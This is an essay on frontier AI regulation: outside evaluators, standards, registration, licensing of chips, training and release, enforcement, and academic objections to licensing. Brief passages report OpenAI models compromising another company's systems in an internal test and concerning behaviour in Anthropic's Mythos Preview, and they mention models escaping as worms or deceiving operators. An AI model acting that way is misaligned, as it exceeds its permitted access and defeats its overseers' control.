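Outsiders have more access than they did in 2023. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *From Principles to Rules* had suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, but these assessors are not regulators, and the arrangement is a pilot.

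Anthropic publishes risk reports, the first more than 100 pages long, that assess its models' capabilities and safeguards together, and it aims to have independent parties review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. This is a useful check, though Anthropic still selects the reviewers.

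Under these arrangements, outside evaluators lack authority above all. They examine what a company has agreed to show them, and its leaders decide whether to release the model. They also lack settled professional standards like those financial auditors use to decide what to examine and when to refuse to sign. OpenAI has supported two California bills, one to build up a system of independent safety assessments and the other to set standards for AI auditors.

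## How would a regulator have monitored and enforced the standards?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to be able to stop a release, which the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic now invite in cannot do. They described three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The third depends on the first two, because a regulator needs a written standard to enforce and a way to find out when a developer has breached it.

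### Writing the standards

The standards would develop from company practice into law, in the stages that Schuett and colleagues had described. Academics and civil society would help developers try out the first practices. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to take part. Government bodies might coordinate the work.

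Standards let a legislature write a general law and leave the details to specialists. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung gave the example of the EU's AI Act, whose draft required data to be "sufficiently representative". An engineer can't apply that phrase until someone specifies which groups the data must cover and how well. European product law has left such details to standards since the 1980s. A law on frontier AI might similarly require adequate testing for help with biological weapons, and a standard would specify how long the testers must spend, what tools they may give the model and which results count as a failure.

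Governments could speed this up by paying for research, offering academics computing power and helping to build a profession of AI auditors. They could also change their purchasing rules to make companies that sell AI to the state for high-stakes uses show that someone had checked it. That would create work for auditors before any law on frontier AI had passed.

In 2023 this building block was mostly a plan. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, Britain had a standards hub, and the European Commission had asked standards bodies to support the AI Act. But little of this work was specific to the most capable models, and the tests for dangerous capabilities were still immature. The paper's other proposals depended on those tests, so they would have to wait for better ones or rely on poor ones.

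### What happened to registration

The paper's abstract lists "registration and reporting requirements", but its section on regulatory visibility doesn't mention registration and instead discusses four other sources of information. Companies could voluntarily disclose information about their models and how they make them. The law could require such disclosures, much as American securities law requires companies to file annual and quarterly financial reports. Regulators could audit developers or have third parties do it. The law could also protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell a regulator that their employer left a failed test out of its report.

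The omission matters because a regulator would find it hard to enforce a duty to report against a company it has never heard of. A usable registration rule would specify who has to register, whether they do so before or after training, and what they must file, all of which "Frontier AI Regulation" leaves open. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung suggested that part of the government might invite developers to say in advance which systems they planned to build and release, though developers could decline.

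Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave registration a clearer role two months later. Under their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to provide information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database. The framework is only an outline, and it covers more than frontier models.

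A regulator that knows a great deal about frontier models is also a target for theft. Anderljung and colleagues recommended strong information security, collecting only clearly necessary information, setting rules on how long to keep it, and showing it to few officials. However, officials who keep fewer records will find it harder to notice a pattern across several companies.

### From certificates to fines

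The mildest way to secure compliance is voluntary certification. The government encourages industry bodies or independent firms to check developers against the standards, and hopes that customers will prefer those that pass. This also gives auditors practice before any compulsory system begins. But a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply, and Anderljung expected competition to discourage companies from acting responsibly. "Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, and probably not even for the leading foundation models of 2023.

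The next step is to make the standards compulsory and give a supervisory authority the power to enforce them. The authority could demand information, inspect sites and order audits, and developers might have to report serious accidents. Anderljung and colleagues took most of their examples from finance. American and European financial regulators publish their decisions against insider traders and market manipulators, naming the offender and describing the offence. They can also impose fines, and European supervisors can withdraw a bank's licence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies, even though nobody needs a licence to be a director. An AI authority could similarly bar a developer from the market even if it had never licensed that developer.

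The paper reserved exclusion from the market, or harsher penalties, for extreme cases. Its example was a company that repeatedly released models capable of significantly helping cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars in damage by breaking the standards, and ignored repeated, explicit instructions from the regulator.

Ordinary supervision can be very close. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that bank regulators can ask for almost any document and penalise a bank that refuses. Since the financial crisis, some large banks have had a regulatory official on the premises who sits in on certain meetings.

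Fines are the weakest part of this step. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat them as a routine business expense. Suppose that releasing a model before finishing its tests is worth $1 billion to a company, that the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, and that the fine is $500 million. The expected penalty is only $250 million, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the rule. A fine of more than $2 billion would raise the expected penalty above the gain. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the harms discussed in "Frontier AI Regulation" could cost far more than any developer is worth. The AI Now Institute thought drug approval gave companies a stronger motive to comply, because they can't sell a drug without it.

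### Two kinds of licence

Under licensing, the government decides whether to permit a risky activity before it takes place. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses "approval regulation" to mean a strict form of licensing, in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that the product is safe. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments already require permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

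Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to release a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that the model met the safety standards to get and keep that permission. "Frontier AI Regulation" compared this with drug approval. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Anderljung compared the procedure to the approval of a new airliner. The company submits extensive documentation to show that it has met each requirement, and the regulator may send independent experts to check, or convene a committee, before it decides. He said that fewer than a dozen such models were coming out each year in 2023, so the caseload would have been small. Carpenter and Ezell later argued in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

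A development licence would apply earlier, before or during training. Anderljung and colleagues thought one might be needed as well, because a model can do harm before its developer asks to release it. Someone might steal it, or hired testers and the company's own staff might already be using it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release its model. If it used the model privately to design chips and sold only the chips, for example, a deployment licence would never apply to the model. A development licence would also let regulators learn about new models sooner and adapt the rules more quickly.

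The argument about internal use looks stronger now than it did in 2023, because a licence for public release would not have covered two cases since then. Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview while its own staff were using the model, and OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during an internal test.

To hold a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. This kind of licence has fewer precedents, and the paper gave two. In the United States, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling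 them, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

Neither precedent covers something that is both easy to copy and unpredictable, as a model is. A stolen pathogen can be copied, like a stolen model, but the pathogen programme's officials work from a list of organisms already known to be dangerous, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A prototype aircraft might also behave in ways its designers didn't expect, but it isn't easy to copy.

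"Frontier AI Regulation" left open whether a government should license the activity or the company. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung said he would license the company as a frontier developer and also require a licence for each frontier model it released. He was less certain about training runs, but would probably require a licence for each of those too.

### How tentative the paper was

Anderljung and colleagues were fairly confident that governments would have to get involved, but they did not recommend that any government introduce licensing in 2023. They reserved licences for the riskiest activities, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that other approaches were inadequate. They also qualified their warning about overburdening the developers of 2023 with the word "potentially". They wrote that if models began to pose a sufficiently severe danger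 to the public, treating them like other high-risk industries "may become warranted".

"Frontier AI Regulation" also listed what a government should have in place before using its strongest powers. The government would need standards and tests good enough to enforce, and a way to update them regularly, because a law passed too early might lock in immature practices. It would also need to avoid burdening AI safety research. It would need expert staff, because a regulator who knows much less than the companies has to rely on what they say, which makes regulatory capture more likely. To guard against capture, the paper suggested measures such as consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between roles, and making former regulators wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. Smaller developers might need subsidies to meet the requirements.

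Developers might also move abroad to escape the rules. The paper proposed applying the rules to the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. A company that moved its laboratory overseas would still have to comply if it wanted to sell to Americans. This works well for a company that wants customers, but not for one that publishes its weights and isn't seeking payment.

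These conditions are in tension with the paper's own account of the danger. If a model can acquire a dangerous ability without warning, the evidence that would justify a licence may only arrive with the model, and a government that starts to legislate then will be late. The paper acknowledged that regulatory regimes take a long time to establish while AI moves quickly, and it urged governments to start on standards and visibility immediately so that stricter measures could follow. That order is sensible, but a regulator with good information and no power to refuse a release could not stop a dangerous one. By 2026 the cyberattack skills of the leading models had gone a long way towards meeting the first condition, while the second, that other approaches were inadequate, remained a matter of judgement.

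### Was it too weak?

The reader whose complaint about the paper's ambition drew replies from Anderljung and Bullock had posted a review online in July 2023. The reviewer was glad that the paper existed but thought its support for licensing was half-hearted and that it left out government oversight of training runs and computing power, as well as when a developer should have to stop a run. The reviewer was harshest about penalties after the fact, arguing that if one non-compliant model might kill everyone, it is useless to name or fine the company afterwards, or to bar it from the market after it has ignored repeated instructions. In the reviewer's view, the government has to prevent the first breach, which requires overseeing training.

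Bullock replied that he knew of no way to guarantee that a breach would never happen, but that current and very-near-future models didn't require such a guarantee. The idea was to set up an ordinary regulatory process before models became dangerous enough to need one, and to use it to shape the next few generations. He accepted that naming and shaming was not enough punishment by itself, but suspected that it might affect the leading laboratories more than people assumed. He also pointed out that the passage on development licences does contemplate an agency overseeing model development, though he conceded that the paper didn't emphasise this.

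Bullock was right that no licensing system achieves perfect compliance; people drive without licences every day. But the reviewer's case doesn't depend on perfect compliance. A licence makes a breach less likely because someone checks the model before release, and for some harms that is the only time when checking helps. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives a similar reason in its appendix, which explains that the authors wanted to regulate the development only of models that could do such serious harm that remedies afterwards would be insufficient. If the problem is defined that way, fines and public reprimands can support prior approval but can't replace it.

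The reviewer was less justified in expecting so many people to agree on stronger proposals. The reviewer had in mind the survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues and the study of model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues, both of which seemed ambitious and widely agreed upon. But those works mainly concerned what companies should do, and people who agree that a laboratory should test its models may still disagree about whether an official should be able to forbid their release. Anderljung had conceded much of the reviewer's criticism in a reply that called for "more intense versions" of the proposals.

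### Finding those who train without a licence

Licensing works only if a regulator can find people who ignore it. Anderljung expected licensed companies to be easier to deal with, because there would be few of them and they would probably want to obey the law. He told 80,000 Hours that a regulator would need to combine several methods to catch anyone operating without a license.

Cloud companies could check that anyone buying more than a certain amount of computing power either held a licence or was doing something that didn't require one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) made a similar proposal three months after "Frontier AI Regulation", drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their clients. Businesses that use AI could report which models they rely on, and the regulator would ask about any it didn't recognise. Licensed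 developers could also watermark their models by repeatedly training them on an odd phrase. Anderljung's example was a model that completes a sentence about him by calling him a leprechaun from Wales. A model in circulation that failed to produce its phrase might be unlicensed.

Monitoring and enforcement get harder as computing becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. Anderljung therefore saw licensing partly as a way to gain time. It would keep the best models under tight control and ahead of those that anyone could use, while developers discovered the dangers and society prepared for weaker groups to have similar models. Current evidence suggests that this time would be short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

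### Licensing the chips as well

Others proposed starting oversight earlier, with the hardware. RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (August 2023) summarised an article in which Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, called for oversight of hardware, training and deployment. The most detailed version is an unsigned, undated policy memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, which proposes requiring a licence at each of the three stages.

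Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 specialised AI chips would need a licence, and would have to secure the chips and report large training runs. A run of more than 10^27 "bit operations" would need a second licence. This would require cybersecurity, isolation of the model until checks were complete, and methods to reduce the chance that it would help design weapons or escape as a computer worm. An independent evaluation would then lead to a third licence, for release. The terms would be easier for a company that only offered online access than for one that published the weights, because the first company could still fix the model later. The memo also called for new laws with criminal penalties.

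The three licences support one another. Publishing a model is as easy as uploading a file, so a regulator that waits until publication has very little chance of stopping it. To intervene earlier, the regulator must know about the training run, which requires knowing where the chips are. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, showed how such a system might apply to two real companies. Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would get one to train a model there, then apply for another to offer the finished model to customers.

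The memo's thresholds are stricter than they look. If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, 10^27 bit operations come to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat below the 10^26 that the paper used as an example. At the illustrative chip speed used earlier, 1,000 chips would take about 20 years to do that many. The low chip limit makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among several sites, but it would also require many owners who could never train a frontier model by themselves to get licences. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND suggested a lighter rule to the Senate in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Owners of more than 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government, secure them and identify customers doing very large computations. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations would undergo an independent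 review, as rocket launches do, and the government could hold back those that failed.

The memo's suggestion to use a model's size, for example 100 billion parameters, to decide which models needed a review before release has aged less well, because much smaller models have since outperformed models of that size. The memo also acknowledged that once someone publishes a model, individuals can modify it with little computing power and pass it on anonymously. No licensing rule can realistically stop them, so control depends on the initial decision to release the model.

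Such a system would also need an agency able to run it, but the 2023 paper did not name one. Smith considered the Commerce Department, which already handled export controls on chips; the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new body. Smith thought the choice mattered less than whether the agency had technical staff, money, computing power and, above all, the freedom to act quickly. The memo suggested that the system could begin without Congress, through conditions on federal contracts and existing national security powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined those powers one by one and found several that could help, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. But it concluded that the full system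 would almost certainly need new legislation.

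## What did academics object to in registration and licensing?

Several academics doubted that such an agency could make registration or licensing work, even if Congress created one. Some thought governments could not enforce a licensing requirement. Others thought regulators would not know what to measure, that the comparison with drug approval was misleading, or that licences would mainly protect the leading companies.

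Most of these critics wrote about licensing in general. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on 10 June, nearly four weeks before "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared. The Brookings essay replied to Altman's proposal to the Senate. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, cited "Frontier AI Regulation" as one of many proposals and thanked Anderljung for his feedback.

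Among the critics, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) addressed *Frontier AI Regulation* most directly, in their article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. The eleven authors, most of them at Stanford, quoted the paper's definition of frontier models and described its case for both kinds of licence. But they attributed the licensing proposals to "OpenAI researchers", who made up at most five of the paper's 24 authors, even counting Shavit.

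### Finding the unlicensed

A malicious developer can ignore a licensing law, so enforcing one requires detecting unlicensed training. Anderljung suggested that data centres could report customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan thought detection would get harder every year, because governments would have to watch smaller and smaller customers as chips and algorithms improved. They expected this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented cooperation between countries.

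They gave two examples of falling costs. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, took only 384 chips and 60 days to train, or 552,960 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put it under $1 million, which requires a price below about $1.81 per chip-hour. That is plausible because large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate, but the figure leaves out staff, data and failed runs.

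But Falcon was far from the frontier. At the illustrative chip speed used earlier, its training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example threshold. Falcon shows that a useful model was cheap to train in 2023, but not that the kind of model they wanted to regulate was.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but would at most "buy a few years of time", because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability would keep falling. That estimate looks reasonable. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a regulator loses track of developers once that cost falls to $1 million. The drop would take about eight and a half years at the rate for image classifiers, and a little over three if the cost falls 73-fold every three years, as in the earlier calculation.

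Events since then support parts of both arguments. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only a handful of American companies work at the frontier, so a threshold that rose with the frontier would still cover few firms. But the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, so the delay before others catch up is shorter than the critics assumed. The companies catching up include Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and are not the crowd of small developers the critics had expected. A regulator could easily identify these Chinese companies, but an American agency could not stop them from training or publishing a model.

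In the Brookings essay, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compared unlicensed AI with pirate radio. He recalled shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because FCC vans can trace a radio signal to its source, while a downloaded model running on a private computer doesn't broadcast anything.

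Anderljung also saw licensing partly as a way to gain time, so he and the critics disagreed more about whether the delay justified the drawbacks than about what a licence could achieve. The answer depends on the danger, since a few months can be enough to repair vulnerable software, but defences against a new pathogen may take years to build.

### What a regulator could measure

Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, asking whether the necessary technology existed for each and whether any agency could run it. They also warned that a workable rule might do little about the harm it targets, or might undermine something else people value. For example, a rule against collecting personal data can make it harder to check a system for racial bias.

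| Tool | Main difficulties | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the public | Developers may be unable to explain a model's answers or foresee its effects, and someone has to check what they disclose | Start quickly, with less political agreement than a ban would need |
| Registration with the government | Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and models change after registration | Identify each model, so that officials can connect accident reports |
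| Licensing | Regulators must set a pass mark for a technology with no single use | Hold developers to minimum standards before release |
| Auditing | The profession is new, lacks settled standards and often has ties to the companies it audits | Check companies' claims without a large government staff |

Registration achieves little unless officials check what companies file. For example, American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, but almost 55% of trials in one sample broke the reporting rules. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. By contrast, there is evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

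Guha and colleagues also worried that the number of models could overwhelm a registry. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 120,000, and even a small share of those could be too many. This is a fair objection to a broad scheme but a weak one to the 2023 proposals. On the projection mentioned earlier, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only dozens of models by 2028. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 221 medical devices containing AI in 2023.

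One of the eleven authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had proposed a registry himself. He published the proposal with Tim O'Reilly and a "Frontier AI Regulation" co-author, Gillian Hadfield, on 12 July 2023, six days after that paper appeared. As Guha and colleagues summarise it, developers of large models would give the government details of each model's design, size, training and data, and the law would forbid anyone to operate an unregistered model. The proposal supplied much of the detail that Anderljung and colleagues had left out.

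Licensing is harder to design than registration because the regulator has to decide what counts as a pass. Guha and colleagues doubted that a regulator could write general standards for a foundation model, since nobody can list everything people will do with one. Cars are easier to test because safety officials can copy the collisions that happen on real roads. "Frontier AI Regulation" avoids part of this problem by focusing on whether a model has particular dangerous capabilities. An examiner can test whether a model helps with nerve agents without knowing what else customers will do with it, although such tests find only the dangers the examiner has thought of.

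Updates are a further problem, because developers change their models often, to fix faults as well as to add abilities, and a regulator has to decide which changes need a new licence. A strict rule would delay repairs, while a lax one would let a company license a harmless version and then make it more capable. The FDA, which had approved 950 devices containing AI by August 2024, has begun to explore plans that let a manufacturer describe certain future changes and get them approved in advance. This approach suits a general model less well than a device with one medical purpose, because the model's developer may not know what an update will enable it to do.

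Government agencies were also short of staff. Guha and colleagues mention a Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI that listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time employees. By comparison, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. A frontier AI regulator would supervise far fewer companies than that, but it would have to compete with those companies for staff.

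### Chatbots and Wikipedia

Guha and colleagues cited the fear of biological weapons as an example of how a rule can fail to address the problem it is meant to solve. In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a class in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how someone might produce them, and pointed to laboratory protocols and to contractors who could do the skilled work.

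In an appendix, Guha and colleagues compared some of the MIT findings with passages from Wikipedia, but they did not run a test of their own. The passages mentioned the same four viruses and included general remarks about synthetic DNA and uneven export controls. The researchers concluded that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers "substantially similar" to those in the MIT study.

The match is close only for the viruses. An encyclopaedia article about security experts' worries over synthetic biology cannot replace a laboratory protocol. The appendix also omits protocols and troubleshooting, where a chatbot would probably help an amateur most. AISI's later results on troubleshooting make the comparison a poor guide to the risk in 2026. But Guha and colleagues were right to ask how much a model adds to what people can already do, and Anderljung and colleagues had already included that question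 in their definition of a dangerous capability.

Both groups also cited the drug-discovery system that proposed toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues had left such systems to other laws, but Guha and colleagues thought the experiment suggested that rules for large language models would not cover smaller systems that were just as dangerous. They thought that if open models would multiply faster than laboratories able to make pathogens, governments might do better to control the laboratories and their suppliers. They particularly wanted investigations of DNA companies outside the industry group that screens orders. Anderljung and colleagues also supported screening, so the two groups mostly disagreed about whether screening made special rules for models less necessary.

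Guha and colleagues recommended starting with lighter measures. Developers would report harmful incidents to the government, as drug and medical device makers do. Independent auditors would check companies' claims, overseen by a body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. That model has its own problems, since the existing body expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. Guha and colleagues advised against a new AI agency because at least eight agencies already had relevant powers. Wheeler did want a new agency, which would set standards for everyone offering AI without licensing them.

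Anderljung and colleagues also wanted incident reports and audits. Incident reporting works best for frequent, limited harms, since a regulator can learn a great deal from a hundred faulty diagnoses. It is much less useful for the harms "Frontier AI Regulation" addressed, because the first report might describe a catastrophe.

### Why drugs are different

Supporters of licensing often pointed to drug approval, as Gary Marcus did at the Senate hearing. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug approval works because the FDA bases its decision on tests it requires, which leads companies to test more than they otherwise would. They add that companies have a strong reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the FDA hasn't approved yet.

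This system depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't fully meet.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct product | A molecule stays the same from patient to patient | Fine-tuning or extra software can change a model's risks |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor has to come forward to get a patent and permission to sell | The leading developers are well known, but many others modify and deploy their models |
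| Measurable risks | Researchers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it happens | Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the worst outcomes, or even list them all |
| Visible testing | Trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registered drugs | Companies do much of the testing privately |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers and doctors help to keep them out of ordinary use | Developers can work abroad, though large training runs need data centres that others can observe |

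Carpenter and Ezell thought measurement was perhaps the biggest obstacle. A drug reviewer can calculate how many of the thousands of patients who took the same molecule had a bad reaction. An AI evaluator may have no comparable record, and may not know what the equivalent of a bad reaction would be. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red teams could likewise miss a disaster that nobody has imagined.

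One reason to control AI more strictly than drugs is that a model is still worth stealing if the company decides not to release it, while there is little risk that someone will steal an abandoned drug for another use. This supports the paper's argument for a development licence, although a licence for something that nobody can yet measure would be even harder to administer.

Drug regulation is also imperfect. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

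Carpenter and Ezell thought that, despite these problems, approval for AI could become workable if a few large companies continued to dominate, if cloud providers could detect big training runs, if tests improved, and if other countries adopted similar minimum rules. They pointed out that American drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. AI regulators could similarly start with registration and reporting, and learn from the results.

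They also saw reason for optimism about competition between countries. Europe's drug rules were once looser than those of the United States, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter. However, foreign rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model can spread across borders far more easily than a dangerous drug.

Learning gradually is risky because some of the lessons in drug regulation came from crises, and Carpenter and Ezell conceded that the worst harms from AI might be hard to escape. The conditions they listed have since developed unevenly. A few companies still lead, which makes supervision practical, but measurement has not clearly improved, and Anthropic has found some judgements getting harder.

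### Who gains from a licence

Licences can favour established companies because small rivals can't afford the cost of compliance. Guha and colleagues cited a study of 63 new drugs and biological products, in which the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. That figure covers far more than applying for approval, but it shows how expensive development can become when a regulator demands extensive trials. Carpenter and Ezell also identified the experiments, more than the approval decision, as the main cost of this kind of regulation.

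How much a licence would protect the leading AI companies depends on where regulators set the threshold. Suppose the tests and paperwork cost $10 million. That would add a tenth to the cost of a $100 million training run, which is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford the chips. For a developer who wanted to train something like Falcon for $1 million, it would multiply the cost by eleven. The objection is therefore weak against a licence limited to the most expensive models, but stronger if regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, as the paper's appendix suggested they might.

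Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a licence that would apply only to dominant platforms. This would burden the largest companies and spare their smaller rivals, so it seems unlikely to shield incumbents from competition. Guha and colleagues objected that it would miss dangerous newcomers, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Addressing one of the two main academic objections would make the other more serious. Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval regulation works partly because an industry has few firms, which the regulator can watch closely. Critics of concentration want AI to have many firms, which would make licensing harder to enforce.

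Kapoor and Narayanan argued that concentration creates its own risks. By mid-2023, thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5, so a single security flaw could affect all of them. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, a person it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss, and their products might influence the opinions of many users. Guha and colleagues, citing Howard among others, added that outsiders find faults more easily when they have access to a system. These drawbacks are real, but licensing is only one cause of concentration, and the price of computing power would leave few companies at the frontier even without licensing.

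### Capture

Companies can also gain influence over the agency that licenses them. Wheeler had seen this at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In the Brookings essay he wrote that broadcasting licences once came with expectations of fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but that these expectations gradually weakened or disappeared at the industry's request. Holders of a valuable licence made money from it, and the money gave them political power to protect it.

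His experience is good evidence that duties attached to a licence can weaken over time. It is weaker evidence about monopoly in AI, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, whereas a government could license any number of models. Wheeler himself noted that, unlike the airwaves, AI algorithms are not scarce. His preferred alternative is also similar to a licence in some ways. The FCC limits the radio signals that household products may emit, and even a talking Elmo toy had to meet those limits. Anyone can try to make such a toy, but it must meet the standard, much as a model would have to under a deployment licence.

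Kapoor and Narayanan saw the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way. They warned that if it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Such lobbying is a reason to look closely at who would write the tests, since in 2023 the companies knew far more about testing frontier models than any government did. It doesn't prove that a rule is bad for the public, because a careful company may sincerely want its careless rivals to face the same rules.

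The remedies Anderljung and colleagues suggested would help with some routes to capture. Waiting periods make it harder for an official to earn a job by being lenient, and independent experts give the agency a second opinion. But none stops a company from lobbying Congress to weaken the law or cut the agency's budget. Independent experts also need access to models, which the companies control unless the law requires them to provide it. Subsidies might let a few more companies compete, although a compliance grant would not cover a $100 million training run. The remedies are sensible precautions, but they are too weak to prevent what Wheeler describes happening to a licensing system over decades.

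The problem remains without licences. Guha and colleagues pointed out that if Congress passes only general principles, companies and agencies will decide what those principles mean in practice, and companies have obvious reasons to choose interpretations that suit them.

### What American courts would ask

A licensing law in the United States would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the likely legal challenges. Both work for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI and regard approval before release as sound policy, so they looked for a form of licensing that judges would uphold.

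The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and software may count as speech. In the 1990s a researcher challenged rules that required a licence for his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that his code was expression, and the dispute ended before it reached the Supreme Court. Based on this and later cases, Mark and Scher expected courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. They thought courts would probably also protect text that people create with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

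If a court treated a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Courts accept some such licensing schemes if the law includes safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Those safeguards are hard to reconcile with drug-style approval, in which the company has to prove its case. Congress could still require developers to submit evidence and make the government defend any refusal in court, but that would be less strict than the FDA's system. Prompt decisions may also be difficult. According to Guha and colleagues, the median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, which is a long time in AI development. Regulators also can't easily write clear standards while researchers disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk,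 and a judge could strike down the law because its standards are unclear.

The court would also ask whether the law restricted particular content. A rule that a model must not give instructions for biological weapons probably does, and it would then face strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored restriction. Mark and Scher thought the government could meet this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar an organisation from training two designated terrorist groups in subjects such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher considered help with biological weapons a similar threat, but warned that some judges might find the loss of human control over AI too abstract. A licence aimed at weapons is therefore easier to defend in court than one aimed at a model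 that deceives its operators, although Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover both.

Mark and Scher expected more trouble from administrative law than from the First Amendment. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance, so the president could not create a full licensing system under existing powers. Even with a new law, the ordinary federal rulemaking process may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Congress could give the agency more freedom to act quickly, but the more discretion officials have to refuse a licence, the harder it is to convince a court that the standards are clear.

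## Would the proposal have shut out open models?

Even if a licensing law survived in court, it would affect some developers far more than others. A company that sells online access to a model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it when a regulator asks, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't do either.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that open release "can be an important public good", because it makes advanced AI cheaper and lets academics study larger models than they otherwise could, which helps the public hold developers to account. They were more cautious about frontier models, and thought it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous capabilities closed until someone had shown that safe release was feasible. They compared this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it. But researchers can usually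 disclose a flaw once it is patched, whereas nobody can say in advance what would end an embargo on a model that helps people make pathogens.

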